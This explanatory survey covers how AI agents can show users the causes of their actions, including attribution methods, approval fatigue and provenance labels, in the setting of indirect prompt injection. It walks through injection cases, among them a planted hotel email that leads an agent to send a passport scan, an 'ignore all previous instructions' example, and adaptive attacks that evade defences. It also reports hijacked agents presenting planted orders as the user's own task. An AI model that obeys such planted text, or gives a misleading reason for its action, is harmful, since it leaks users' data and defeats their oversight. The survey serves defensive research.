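# Explaining an AI agent's actions to its user: data and action attribution, injected instructions, and explanation fatigue

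## What an agent's explanation shows, and why planted instructions make it matter

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. The user states a goal and the agent picks the steps, so products often explain what the agent is doing. They may show a line of text with its reasons, a list of the documents it drew on, or an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or deny a pending action. These explanations help users catch ordinary mistakes, and they are also useful for security. An outsider can write instructions into an email or a web page in the hope that an agent will follow them, and the explanation may be the user's only chance to notice. That chance depends on whether the explanation is accurate and whether the user still reads explanations after seeing dozens of them.

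### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop: the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In practice the user's request goes into the model's context, the text from which the model works. The model then writes a tool call, which is one action with its arguments (a recipient, a file, an amount). Ordinary software executes the call and adds whatever comes back to the context, and the model writes its next call from this longer text. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, put the loop into symbols:

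aₜ = π(· | Hₜ), where Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, π is the model, and Hₜ is the history available to it. The starting input o₀ holds the user's request or the developer's standing instructions, and the later o's hold tool outputs. The request and a stranger's email enter the same history as text, and the formula gives the request no authority over the email. Developers train models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, but OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) still describes robustness to prompt injection as a hard, open problem.

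In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them against the user's wishes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to respond to the night's emails, and instructions in one of them lead the agent to find the user's bank statements and share them with the attacker. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "exposure state" for the agent's context at the first step that contains the injected tool output. No monitor can detect the injection before that step, so an explanation has to reach the user between that step and the harmful call.

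In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that an agent cannot ignore every instruction in returned content and remain useful. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is genuine, and an agent that ignores all such claims will ignore the true ones too. They also built 4,200 pairs of work emails and gave them to an email assistant that could send replies. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent no replies. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those with a false claim of authority. SecAlign-70B, a version with extra training against injections, did worse, at 85.1% and 88.2%. The set-up was permissive, since the standing instructions allowed action where appropriate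 and some neutral emails said that an assistant's reply would be welcome. Both models failed on polite requests in plausible business mail, but sent nothing in response to 4,300 human-written injections from an earlier public challenge.

### Four things a screen can show

A user asks an agent to summarise her unread mail. The agent calls the mail tool and gets back four messages. One looks like a hotel's booking confirmation, but below the dates of the stay is an instruction for any AI assistant handling the mailbox to forward the guest's passport scan to a check-in address. The agent searches the user's files, finds the scan, and prepares to send it. At that point, a screen could show her any of the following.

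| On the screen | In the mail example |
|---|---|
| The action and its arguments | Send an email with passport.pdf attached to an address the user has never written to |
| The data used (data attribution) | Attachment: the user's documents folder. Recipient: the hotel's message |
| The input that caused the action (action attribution) | The line in the hotel's message that asks for a passport scan |
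| The agent's stated reason (self-explanation) | "Completing the check-in for your upcoming stay" |

In this case the action alone reveals the attack, because a summary does not require outgoing mail or a passport. OpenAI advises users to make this check before they confirm, by asking whether the action looks right and whether the information is appropriate to share. The check fails when the harm does not appear in the call. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the approval prompt then shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. They distinguish a local violation, which is evident from the call and its arguments, from a cumulative one, which a reviewer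 can recognise only by relating the call to earlier steps. Commands can also be opaque. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

Some injections add no action. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) distinguishes attacks that change which actions the agent takes, such as adding an unrequested payment, from content-only manipulation, which keeps the actions but changes a recipient, an amount or the wording of the answer. A planted line that made the agent leave a bank's fraud alert out of the mail summary would be content-only manipulation. The user would see the summary she had asked for and no unexpected action to deny.

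Data attribution identifies which inputs supplied the content of an output or action. In the mail example, it would trace the recipient's address to the hotel's message, which strongly suggests that the message prompted the action. But if the planted line instead asked the agent to send the scan to a friend in the user's address book, whose mailbox the attacker already controls, both the attachment and the address would come from the user's own data. An accurate list of sources for the arguments would then omit the hotel's message. To address this gap, *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that reviews risky tool calls, also gives its reviewing model texts that supplied no argument value, with a tag warning that the agent retrieved them before the action and could have read them.

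Action attribution is the attempt to find the input that made the agent choose an action. Qian and colleagues score each earlier component of the agent's history for its contribution to the action, then score the sentences within the most influential components. In one of their cases, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. A search for errors would find nothing because nothing failed, but their method traces the refund to stored memories of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. In the mail example, a correct attribution would show the user the hotel's line, regardless of who the recipient was or how harmless the file name looked. This is the most direct way to reveal a planted request, but the attribution is an estimate, and a wrong estimate could point to the user's own request and make the action look like something she had ordered.

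The agent's stated reason is the easiest of the four to produce and the least safe to rely on, because it comes from the same model that has just read the attacker's text. A candid reason ("the hotel's message asks for your passport") would expose the attack, but hijacked agents often describe the planted instruction as a step in the user's own task. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 was collecting negative restaurant reviews when it came across a fake policy notice designed to make it click a button. It reasoned that it had to click the button and accept the terms to see the full reviews.

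Models often seem to leave manipulation unmentioned in their reasoning. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes an experiment that used planted text about a fictitious concept to influence how models ranked listings. Another model then searched 1,600 reasoning traces per condition for any sign that the ranking model had noticed an attempt to manipulate it. Most models essentially never mentioned one, although they could recognise the concept as fake when asked directly. Only Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the text at a consistent rate. These attacks promoted a listing rather than ordering a tool call, so the result applies only loosely to the passport case. Still, a user who checks an agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion is relying on a warning that most of these models hardly ever gave.

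### The recommendation of June 2025 and its cautions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers explain agents' actions, though not as the main defence. Its six design patterns restrict what an agent can do, on the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any consequential action once the agent has read it. An appendix adds practices that every agent should adopt as far as possible. One of these, "Data and action attribution", is to present an agent's outcomes in an accessible way, for example by explaining the reasoning or referring to the data that supports it.

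The advice comes with two cautions. Attribution is difficult to make robust (they cite ContextCite, a method of tracing a model's output to passages in its context). Users may also ignore the additional information if it "exceeds their expectation or becomes too tedious to review" (they cite a study of privacy notifications in apps).

The entry is two sentences long, and its heading is broader than the two suggestions it gives, which are explained reasoning (a self-explanation) and supporting data (data attribution). Neither necessarily identifies the input that caused the action. In the mail example, an agent could follow both suggestions by saying that it was completing the hotel check-in and citing the passport file, without telling the user about the planted line.

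Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that asking users to confirm actions is effective in theory but carries its own risk, because tired or overloaded people can approve unsafe actions. They hope that better data attribution will make this checking more efficient. However, attribution also gives a tired reviewer one more thing to read. Their separate advice on user confirmation warns against mental fatigue and adds that experts often ignore valuable suggestions, while lay users often rely on them too much.

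Two of their case studies illustrate the difficulty. For an email assistant, they expect a sufficiently vigilant user to stop many attacks by reviewing each consequential action. But without very fine-grained data attribution, even that user might miss sensitive data that the agent had encoded in non-printing characters. Reviewing is also much harder by voice than on a desktop screen. For a tool that summarises product reviews, they consider having the model cite a snippet for every advantage and drawback. The shopper must then read, validate and perhaps count the snippets, and will still not learn why the tool left out other products. Attackers can also observe the pattern of citations and write new reviews to exploit it. They reasoned about these designs but did not test them on users.

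Companies that sell agents have since raised the same concern. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told a United States government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to show reviewers summaries that look harmless.

### Explanation fatigue and what resembles it

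Explanation fatigue is a decline in the attention users give to explanations as these become frequent or tedious. The term should be used with care. Medicine has longer experience with alarms than computing has with agents, yet *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review that set out to harmonise definitions of alarm fatigue, found that many publications described it only loosely or did not formally define it. A user who approves the passport email may have explanation fatigue, but there are at least three other possible reasons for the approval.

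One is habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly. The standard definition, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes tiredness of the senses or muscles. To show habituation, researchers have to follow the same people over many exposures, and it helps to test whether changing the appearance slows the decline. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, did both with permission warnings on phones. Adherence fell substantially over three weeks, but much more slowly when the warnings varied in appearance. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, found that habituation to a frequent, harmless notification carried over to a one-time security warning, especially when the two looked alike. They attribute this to generalisation between similar stimuli, not to fatigue. A new design might therefore regain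 a habituated user's attention, but it would do little for a user who has concluded that the explanations are tedious and uninformative.

A single screen can overload people with information the first time they see it. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) reports an experiment in which showing people all of a model's internals made them worse at detecting its flaws, probably because there was too much to take in. The right way to test for this overload is to compare fuller and sparser screens among people seeing them for the first time.

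Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested overload and desensitisation separately in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting a reminder, which fits overload. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, whereas desensitisation would predict a decline. The distinction matters because overload calls for fewer uninformative alerts, while desensitisation calls for presenting them in a new way. However, the overload in this study builds up over a whole visit, and the study measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they read them.

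Even an attentive user can over-rely on an AI system, meaning she accepts its output when it is wrong. For example, she might read that the agent is completing her check-in, remember that she booked a hotel, and approve the wrong action. Shorter or less frequent explanations would not help her. Showing overreliance requires trials that include wrong explanations or actions and measure how often people accept them.

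A log of approvals doesn't by itself show why a user approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, cautions designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. Users would also approve many actions in a row if the agent had been right every time.

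### The chain from attribution to protection

Attribution protects a user only if it is correct, shown, read and understood, and then changes her decision. The probability that all five steps succeed is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of these probabilities were 90% (an invented figure), attribution would protect her only about 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

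In the mail example, a correct attribution identifies the hotel's line as the cause. The product must show this to the user before the email leaves, because a log she can open the next day comes too late. She must read the explanation and understand that the line came from an outsider and that her own request did not call for it. That step is not trivial. Salerno and colleagues found that even software practitioners understand what they can observe and review, but are less clear about an agent's decisions and use of data. The user must then deny the agent's request, even though she would rather move on.

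She might also deny it without any attribution, just because she saw the word "passport". To show that attribution protects people, a trial therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same action without it. The trial also needs harmless requests, because an interface can lower the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful requests that reviewers approve, by making people reject everything. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues also measure the share of legitimate requests that reviewers approve.

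## Tests of methods that find which text caused an action

One way to find out whether a sentence caused an action is to delete the sentence and check whether the agent still takes the action. Most methods of action attribution build on this test. Some produce a ranking of steps or sentences that a person could read, while others produce a verdict that software uses to block the action.

### Attribution by removal

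Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed deletion into a general method for tracing a model's output to its context. They distinguish the text that caused a statement from the text that supports it, and their method looks for the cause. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence caused the false statement, but nothing in the context supports it. They report that ContextCite can consistently identify planted text that controls a model's response.

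The method first splits the context into d parts, usually sentences. A list of ones and zeros, v = (v₁, …, v_d), records which parts stay in and which come out. The model then calculates how likely it would be to produce its original response R from the remaining parts and the user's query Q:

f(v) = p(R | the parts kept in v, Q)

The model does not write a new response at this stage. It only scores the old one. After repeating this for many random choices of v, ContextCite fits a linear model to the results:

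log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side is the log-odds of the response. Log-odds are easier to fit with a straight line than probabilities because they aren't limited to values between 0 and 1. Each weight wⱼ is the score of part j, the amount that its presence adds to the log-odds. To choose the weights, ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The penalty makes most weights exactly zero, which is suitable because usually only a handful of sentences affect a given statement. In one example, ContextCite needed only 32 random deletions for a context of 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence in turn, known as leave-one-out, would have taken 98.

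In the mail example, the user wanted only a summary, but the agent searched her files for a passport scan. The probabilities below are invented and apply to the moment this search began.

| Text left in the context | Probability of the search | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All four messages | 90% | 2.2 |
| All except the planted line | 1% | −4.6 |
| All except the hotel's booking details | 75% | 1.1 |
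| The hotel's message only | 90% | 2.2 |
| All except the planted line and the booking details | 0.33% | −5.7 |

Weights of 6.8 for the planted line, 1.1 for the booking details and 0 for the other three messages, with b = −5.7, reproduce every row. For example, the full context gives −5.7 + 6.8 + 1.1 + 0 = 2.2. LASSO's penalty would shrink these weights a little. An interface could then highlight the planted line as the main cause of the search.

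Deleting one part at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. If the attacker put the same line in two messages, deleting either copy would leave the probability of the action at 90%, and both copies would score zero. Random deletions sometimes remove both copies and reveal their joint effect, but a linear model can only divide that effect between them.

Agents can create such copies themselves. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *CausalArmor* that an agent may restate a planted instruction in its own reasoning. Cleaning the email is then not enough, because the agent can still follow the restated instruction. Their defence therefore also replaces that reasoning with a placeholder.

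CausalArmor uses leave-one-out to compare the user's request with each piece of outside content. The influence of a piece of text X on an action Y is

Δ(X) = log p(Y | full context) − log p(Y | context without X)

The software divides each score by the length of the action's text, then flags any outside content whose influence exceeds that of the user's request by more than a chosen margin. Suppose deleting the user's request for a summary lowers the probability of the passport search only from 90% to 88%. The request then has an influence of about 0.02, against 4.5 for the planted line. Kim and colleagues call it a dominance shift when outside content outweighs the request in this way. They do not treat a low score for the request alone as a sign of attack, since a confused agent may also drift from what the user wanted. The user needs to know whether the action came from her or from someone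 else, and comparing the two scores comes close to showing this.

All these scores require the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. CausalArmor therefore calculates them with a smaller open model. That saves time, but *AttriBoT* (2024), a study of faster ways to approximate leave-one-out, found that attributions from smaller stand-in models matched the target model's attributions less closely.

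### AttriGuard: running the step again with weaker commands

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) does not need probabilities. The software rewrites outside content to weaken any commands in it, then checks whether the agent still proposes the same tool call. Deleting the content would not work well, because an agent cannot summarise messages that are no longer there.

1. The agent proposes a tool call from the full text of everything it has read, and AttriGuard holds the call back.
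2. A second language model rewrites the outside content. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and instructions into third-person reports. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens stated reasons, so that a claim that a payment is required becomes a claim that it is relevant.
3. The agent's model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier actions word for word, and the rewritten content. From these it proposes its next call again.
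4. AttriGuard compares the two proposals. The original call fails if the second proposal does not use the same tool, and passes if the tool and arguments both match. If only the tool matches, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.
5. AttriGuard executes a call that passes. If the call fails, the agent gets an empty result and a warning to keep to the user's task.

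The third step keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed. If the second run started from the beginning instead, small differences in planning would accumulate, and the calls might stop matching even without an attack. In the mail example, the rewritten message would merely report that the text asks for a passport scan. If the agent no longer proposed the file search after reading this version, AttriGuard would block the search.

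The agent continues to work from the original text, and AttriGuard uses the rewritten version only for the check. He et al. also tested a design in which the agent works from the rewritten text throughout. GPT-4.1-mini completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks under that design, compared with 70.6% under the standard one, because rewriting can damage details the agent needs.

The main tests of AttriGuard used four models from 2024 and 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and banking, and Agent Security Bench supplied a further 400 attacks. AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four kinds of static (fixed-wording) attack to 0%. Without a defence, the most effective of these attacks succeeded against Gemini in 33.0% of AgentDojo cases.

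He et al. report that AttriGuard reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 3%, but the effect varied widely. On AgentDojo, Gemini completed more tasks with AttriGuard than without it (67.4% against 57.6%), while Llama completed fewer (54.4% against 59.8%). Llama's performance on travel tasks fell by roughly 20%, which they attribute to long sequences of tool calls that varied between the original run and the replay. CaMeL, which plans the work before the agent reads outside data, also stopped every static attack but completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks with Gemini.

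The defended agent uses about twice as many tokens as an undefended one. Llama's input rose from 22,770 to 45,419 tokens per task, but Gemini's hardly rose, because the undefended Gemini had used tokens carrying out the attackers' tasks. These counts exclude the second language model's tokens. With that model's time included, the average time per task rose from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds on Llama.

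Fixed wording is an easy test because developers can train a model or a filter to recognise it, so He and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack. Their automated attacker had information about how the defence worked and which calls it had blocked, and could revise its text up to 200 times per case. They used 61 randomly chosen AgentDojo cases and AttriGuard's stricter setting. For each model, they compared AttriGuard with the three defences that had done best against static attacks.

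| Defence | How it works | Gemini: static → adaptive | Llama: static → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A trained classifier looks for injected text | 4.9% → 52.5% | 0% → 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | A language model removes injected instructions | 0% → 29.5% | 0% → 41.0% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's choice with one made without the user's request | 0% → 82.0% | Not among the three |
| MetaSecAlign | Extra training against injections | Not among the three | 1.6% → 24.6% |
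| AttriGuard | Replays the step with weaker commands | 0% → 6.6% | 0% → 9.8% |

The 6.6% on Gemini is four successes in 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. Even the upper end is well below the best competing result. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes against AttriGuard on Gemini. The attacker also tried and failed to manipulate the rewriting model, for instance by demanding that nobody modify the request during processing.

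All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker did this by removing the command and leaving only a remark that the site had more detailed information. An agent looking for information might reasonably open such a page, so the agent still made the call in the replay. Rewriting can weaken a command, but it has little effect on a remark that makes a page sound useful.

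### When the user has told the agent to obey the document

He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user leaves a decision to content that an attacker can edit. Their example is the request "Complete the to-do list in this file". Anyone who can edit the file can add an item, and the agent will carry it out as the user asked. The replay would probably reproduce the call, since the command comes from the user and the rewritten file still contains the item.

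The exclusion doesn't cover every task in which a page legitimately affects the agent's action. Suppose a user tells the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page legitimately determines who gets the email, but an attacker who wants the agent to email Carol still has to add a command, so that case stays in the test. AttriGuard's evaluation also leaves out attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as a planted line that makes it omit a bank's fraud alert from a summary. Together, the two exclusions removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 combinations of task and attack.

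He and colleagues argue that attribution in the to-do list case is correct that the user's request supports the action, but cannot establish whether the list is authentic. The travel refund email that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe poses the same difficulty. An explanation that traced the added to-do item to the user's request would be accurate, but it would reassure her about an action she never intended.

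### Finding the step, then the sentence

AttriGuard decides only whether the user's request supports each call or outside content drove it, so it does not identify the hotel's line as the cause. *AgentSentry* (2026), a different system from Agent-Sentry, does not rank sentences either, but it separates the influence of the user's request from that of outside content more explicitly. It replays a step with the user's input either intact or masked, and with the returned content either original or cleaned, then compares the four results.

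The method of Qian and colleagues, published in January 2026, can locate the line itself. It analyses a completed run at two levels. It first reveals the history to the model one component at a time (a user message, a tool result, a piece of reasoning) and records how much each new component raises the log-probability of the final action a:

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

A component with a large gain gets a closer look, in which the method scores each of its sentences s by adding two quantities:

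Drop(s) = log p(a | context) − log p(a | context without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | context)

Drop is high if the action becomes unlikely without the sentence, and Hold is high if the sentence is enough to make the action likely. The context here ends at the component being examined. Adding the two scores cancels the full-context term and leaves log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | context without s). A sentence therefore scores well if the action is more likely given that sentence alone than given the rest of the context.

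In the injection case study, a user asks a personal assistant to read the latest email about a project. The email contains an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and send the user's Amazon address data to an outsider, and the agent obeys. The first level of the analysis identified the tool result that contained the email. The second level scored the planted instruction much higher than the surrounding text. A user who saw that instruction beside the pending action would have good reason to stop the action, although the wording was so blatant that she might also have noticed it by skimming the email.

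The supporting evidence is limited. Qian and colleagues built eight runs with Llama 3.1 70B, and five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action. A sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The method's top-ranked sentence was correct 93.8% of the time, compared with 81.3% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite, but with eight runs, that 12.5-point difference is equivalent to a single run. The labels also record what people found plausible, which may not be what influenced the model.

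The mail example shows a further difficulty with the first level. Before the agent can attach passport.pdf to an email, it has to learn the file's name from a search. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of the exact call is one in a million after the user's request, one in ten thousand after the hotel's message arrives, and 90% after the file search. The hotel's message gets a gain of 4.6 and the search result 9.1. The method would rank the search result first, even though it only supplied the name of a file that the hotel's message had told the agent to find.

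### A larger test on recorded runs

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) tested this kind of scoring on far more cases. Its benchmark has 1,351 recorded runs from AgentDojo and two parts of another security benchmark, Agent3Sigma, and covers ordinary task actions, unsafe actions and refusals. Each run has a label for the one earlier component that mainly caused the behaviour. Some unsafe runs also have labels for intermediate components that either passed the attacker's influence along or helped carry out the harmful act.

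They tested two simple methods. The incremental method adds components one at a time, like the first level of Qian and colleagues' method. Leave-one-out removes each component in turn from the full history. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Behaviour | Runs scored | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task action | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
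| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

For unsafe actions, then, the better method identified the wrong component almost half the time. This does not directly contradict the 93.8% from the eight-run test, because that test measured how well a method could find a sentence within a component already known to be important, whereas a product would have to find the component first.

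Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause of an unsafe action first in 85.2% of runs when the cause came immediately before the action, but in only 36.8% when at least one other component came between them. This drop matters for planted instructions because an agent often has to search for a file or look up an address before it can take the harmful action. In the mail example, the file search comes between the hotel's message and the outgoing email.

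Leave-one-out was also better at finding components that helped carry out the unsafe action than those that had spread the attacker's influence. On the AgentDojo runs with labelled intermediate components, its top three picks included 80.4% of the first kind but only 23.3% of the second, a figure based on just 30 runs. If the pattern holds, a user might see an accurate list of the steps that led to a leak without learning who had prompted them.

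For ordinary actions, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in only 37.2% of cases, and in 12.0% when that cause was not the immediately preceding component. Most of an agent's actions are ordinary, so explanations based on this method would often be wrong, and a user who noticed might reasonably stop reading them.

The labels are uncertain. Chen and colleagues used language models to write and review them, along with automatic checks and human verification. They acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable.

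### Why one action can have several correct explanations

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) argues that a single label per action leaves unclear which question the label answers. In the paper's example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. A method that returns one cause has to choose between these, although each is correct for a different question.

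Likewise, action attribution traces the passport email to the hotel's message, and data attribution traces its attachment to the user's documents folder. A score based on the probability of the whole tool call mixes the two, because the call contains both the decision to send and the file name.

Liu and colleagues therefore make the question part of the task. Their benchmark contains 1,396 questions about recorded agent actions, of four types: which policy governed an action, where an argument came from, how an earlier failure affected a later step, and what led to an unsafe action. The correct source is the step at which the relevant information or instruction first took effect. Later steps that pass it on count as intermediate evidence.

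Their method uses small open models to analyse the run, so it does not need access to the model that acted. For each question, it constructs an alternative action that lacks the feature in question. If the question is about the attachment, for example, the alternative would be to proceed without committing to that file. The method then measures how sensitive the model's preference for the real action over the alternative is to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the history, and gives more weight to tokens related to the question:

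score of token i = aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ / τ)

Here aᵢ is the sensitivity, Rᵢ is the token's similarity in meaning to the question, and τ controls how much that similarity matters. The method adds up the token scores within each step, adjusts for length, and ranks the steps. This takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, whereas the deletion methods tested needed 41 to 64 forward passes. Three small models each produce a ranking. If all three rank the same step first, that step is the answer. Otherwise, another small language model chooses from their leading candidates.

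This system identified the correct source for 64.5% of the 1,041 questions kept back for testing. The best of the large commercial models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 60.4% right when it read the run and answered directly. Accuracy varied widely between types of question.

| Question | Small-model system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
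| How did an earlier failure affect it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did this argument come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |

The result for unsafe actions is encouraging, but each question concerns an action that the benchmark has already classed as unsafe. A user looking at an approval prompt first has to decide whether the action is unsafe. All the unsafe cases come from AgentDojo, so high accuracy on them may not extend to other kinds of attack.

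The system did worst on questions about where an argument came from, which are the usual subject of data attribution. In 73.3% of its errors on these questions, it chose a later mention of the information instead of the first one. In one case, a postcode came from a customer's order history, but the system cited a later step that had reused it. In the mail example, a system that made the same mistake could cite the agent's own draft as the source of the recipient's address, which would hide that the address came from the hotel's message.

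Liu and colleagues tested whether the rankings depended on the question by keeping the run and the action the same and substituting a question of another type. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct source always comes first and falls as that source moves down the list. The score for the original source fell from 0.671 to 0.355, while the score for the source that was correct for the new question was 0.695, showing that the system changed its answer to suit the question.

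Liu and colleagues also found that a small model could be useful for attribution even if it often disagreed with the acting model about what to do. In *AttriBoT*, smaller models gave less faithful attributions, but that study compared the small model's scores with the target model's, while Liu and colleagues compared rankings with labels that people had checked. A ranking can match what a human reader considers the source without showing what influenced the model. Liu and colleagues say their method traces the visible basis of an action, not its causes inside the model.

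Even though the questions were specific, at least one of two experienced reviewers flagged 246 of the 1,396 labels (17.6%), always because another source was also plausible. The reviewers then discussed these cases and agreed on a single reference answer for each. An interface that shows only one source for such an action would make the answer look more certain than it was to the people who wrote the labels.

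### Tests without users

None of these accuracy figures measures whether a person would understand an attribution or act on it. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compare rankings with labels, and AttriGuard blocks calls without asking anyone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions help a language model verify its own statements. A language model reads every highlighted passage it receives, but a busy person may not.

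Even a correct attribution could mislead a user. They might take the hotel's line about a passport scan for a genuine check-in requirement and approve the email because the explanation seems to justify it. A test on people would have to count such approvals as well as refusals.

The two ranking benchmarks also don't test how well attribution methods work when an attacker tries to mislead them. They use recorded runs in which the planted text was meant only to control the agent. The website attack on AttriGuard suggests how an attacker might control the agent and mislead the method together, by replacing a command with a fact that makes the action look like part of the user's task.

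AttriGuard is more likely to block legitimate calls by mistake on long tasks. He et al. suggest that products could ask the user to confirm flagged calls on these tasks instead of blocking them, but they did not test this. Suppose, using invented rates, that one call in 1,000 is an attack and that AttriGuard flags every attack and 2% of harmless calls. The user would see about 20 false alarms for every real attack, and her protection would depend on how carefully she still read the confirmation prompts after dismissing the false ones.

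## Records of where an agent's data came from

The methods above estimate what happened inside a model. Ordinary software can instead keep a log outside the model, called a provenance record. The software labels each piece of data with its source on arrival, then copies the label onto whatever the agent makes from that data. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976. Because ordinary code writes the log, harmful instructions in an email don't change the entries, even if the agent follows them.

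### From the hotel's message to the attachment

Data gets its first label from the system or tool that delivers it. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) note in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* that corporate mail servers already mark outside messages as external, and that document systems store who may read a file. A developer can also fix a label for each tool. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) treats the output of the tool for sending Gmail as trusted, because the tool returns only a confirmation, and treats text from outside sources as untrusted.

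For the passport email, the record might look like this:

| Item | Where it came from | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel's message | Inbox, outside sender | Untrusted | The user and the sender |
| The check-in address | Text extracted from the hotel's message | Untrusted | The user and the sender |
| passport.pdf | The user's documents folder | Trusted | The user |
| The outgoing email | The check-in address as recipient, passport.pdf as attachment | Untrusted | The user |

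Software can trace the last row to the hotel's message and the documents folder, and an approval prompt could show the user that path. The Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval interface by Hossain and colleagues, displays this kind of record, which a trusted monitor keeps.

The table's integrity labels show whether an outsider could have tampered with the data, and its confidentiality labels show who may see it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies that software can check against these labels before it executes a tool call, and the passport email fails both. The "trusted action" policy allows a call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The "permitted flow" policy allows a call to send data only if every recipient may already read it.

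### How the untrusted label spreads

When the agent makes an item z from x and y, the basic rule for its label ℓ is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The join operation, written ⊔, combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. Joining trusted and untrusted gives untrusted, and joining two lists of permitted readers leaves only the people on both. The outgoing email in the table is therefore untrusted, and only the user may read it.

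In an ordinary program, software can track which variables go into each calculation, but a language model takes in its whole context at once. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, describe a call to a model as a boundary that no existing program analysis can cross. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise calls the spread of labels through language models an open problem. For now, software has to treat every input as having affected the output.

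Suppose the other three messages in the user's inbox come from colleagues and are trusted. The agent reads all four together, so the label of its context is

trusted ⊔ trusted ⊔ trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

From then on, everything the model writes is untrusted, including the summary, a calendar entry for a colleague's meeting, and a thank-you note to another colleague. If the agent also opens the passport scan, only the user may read anything it writes afterwards. The thank-you note then fails both policies, even though it has nothing to do with the hotel or the passport. Siddiqui and colleagues use the established term "label creep" for this.

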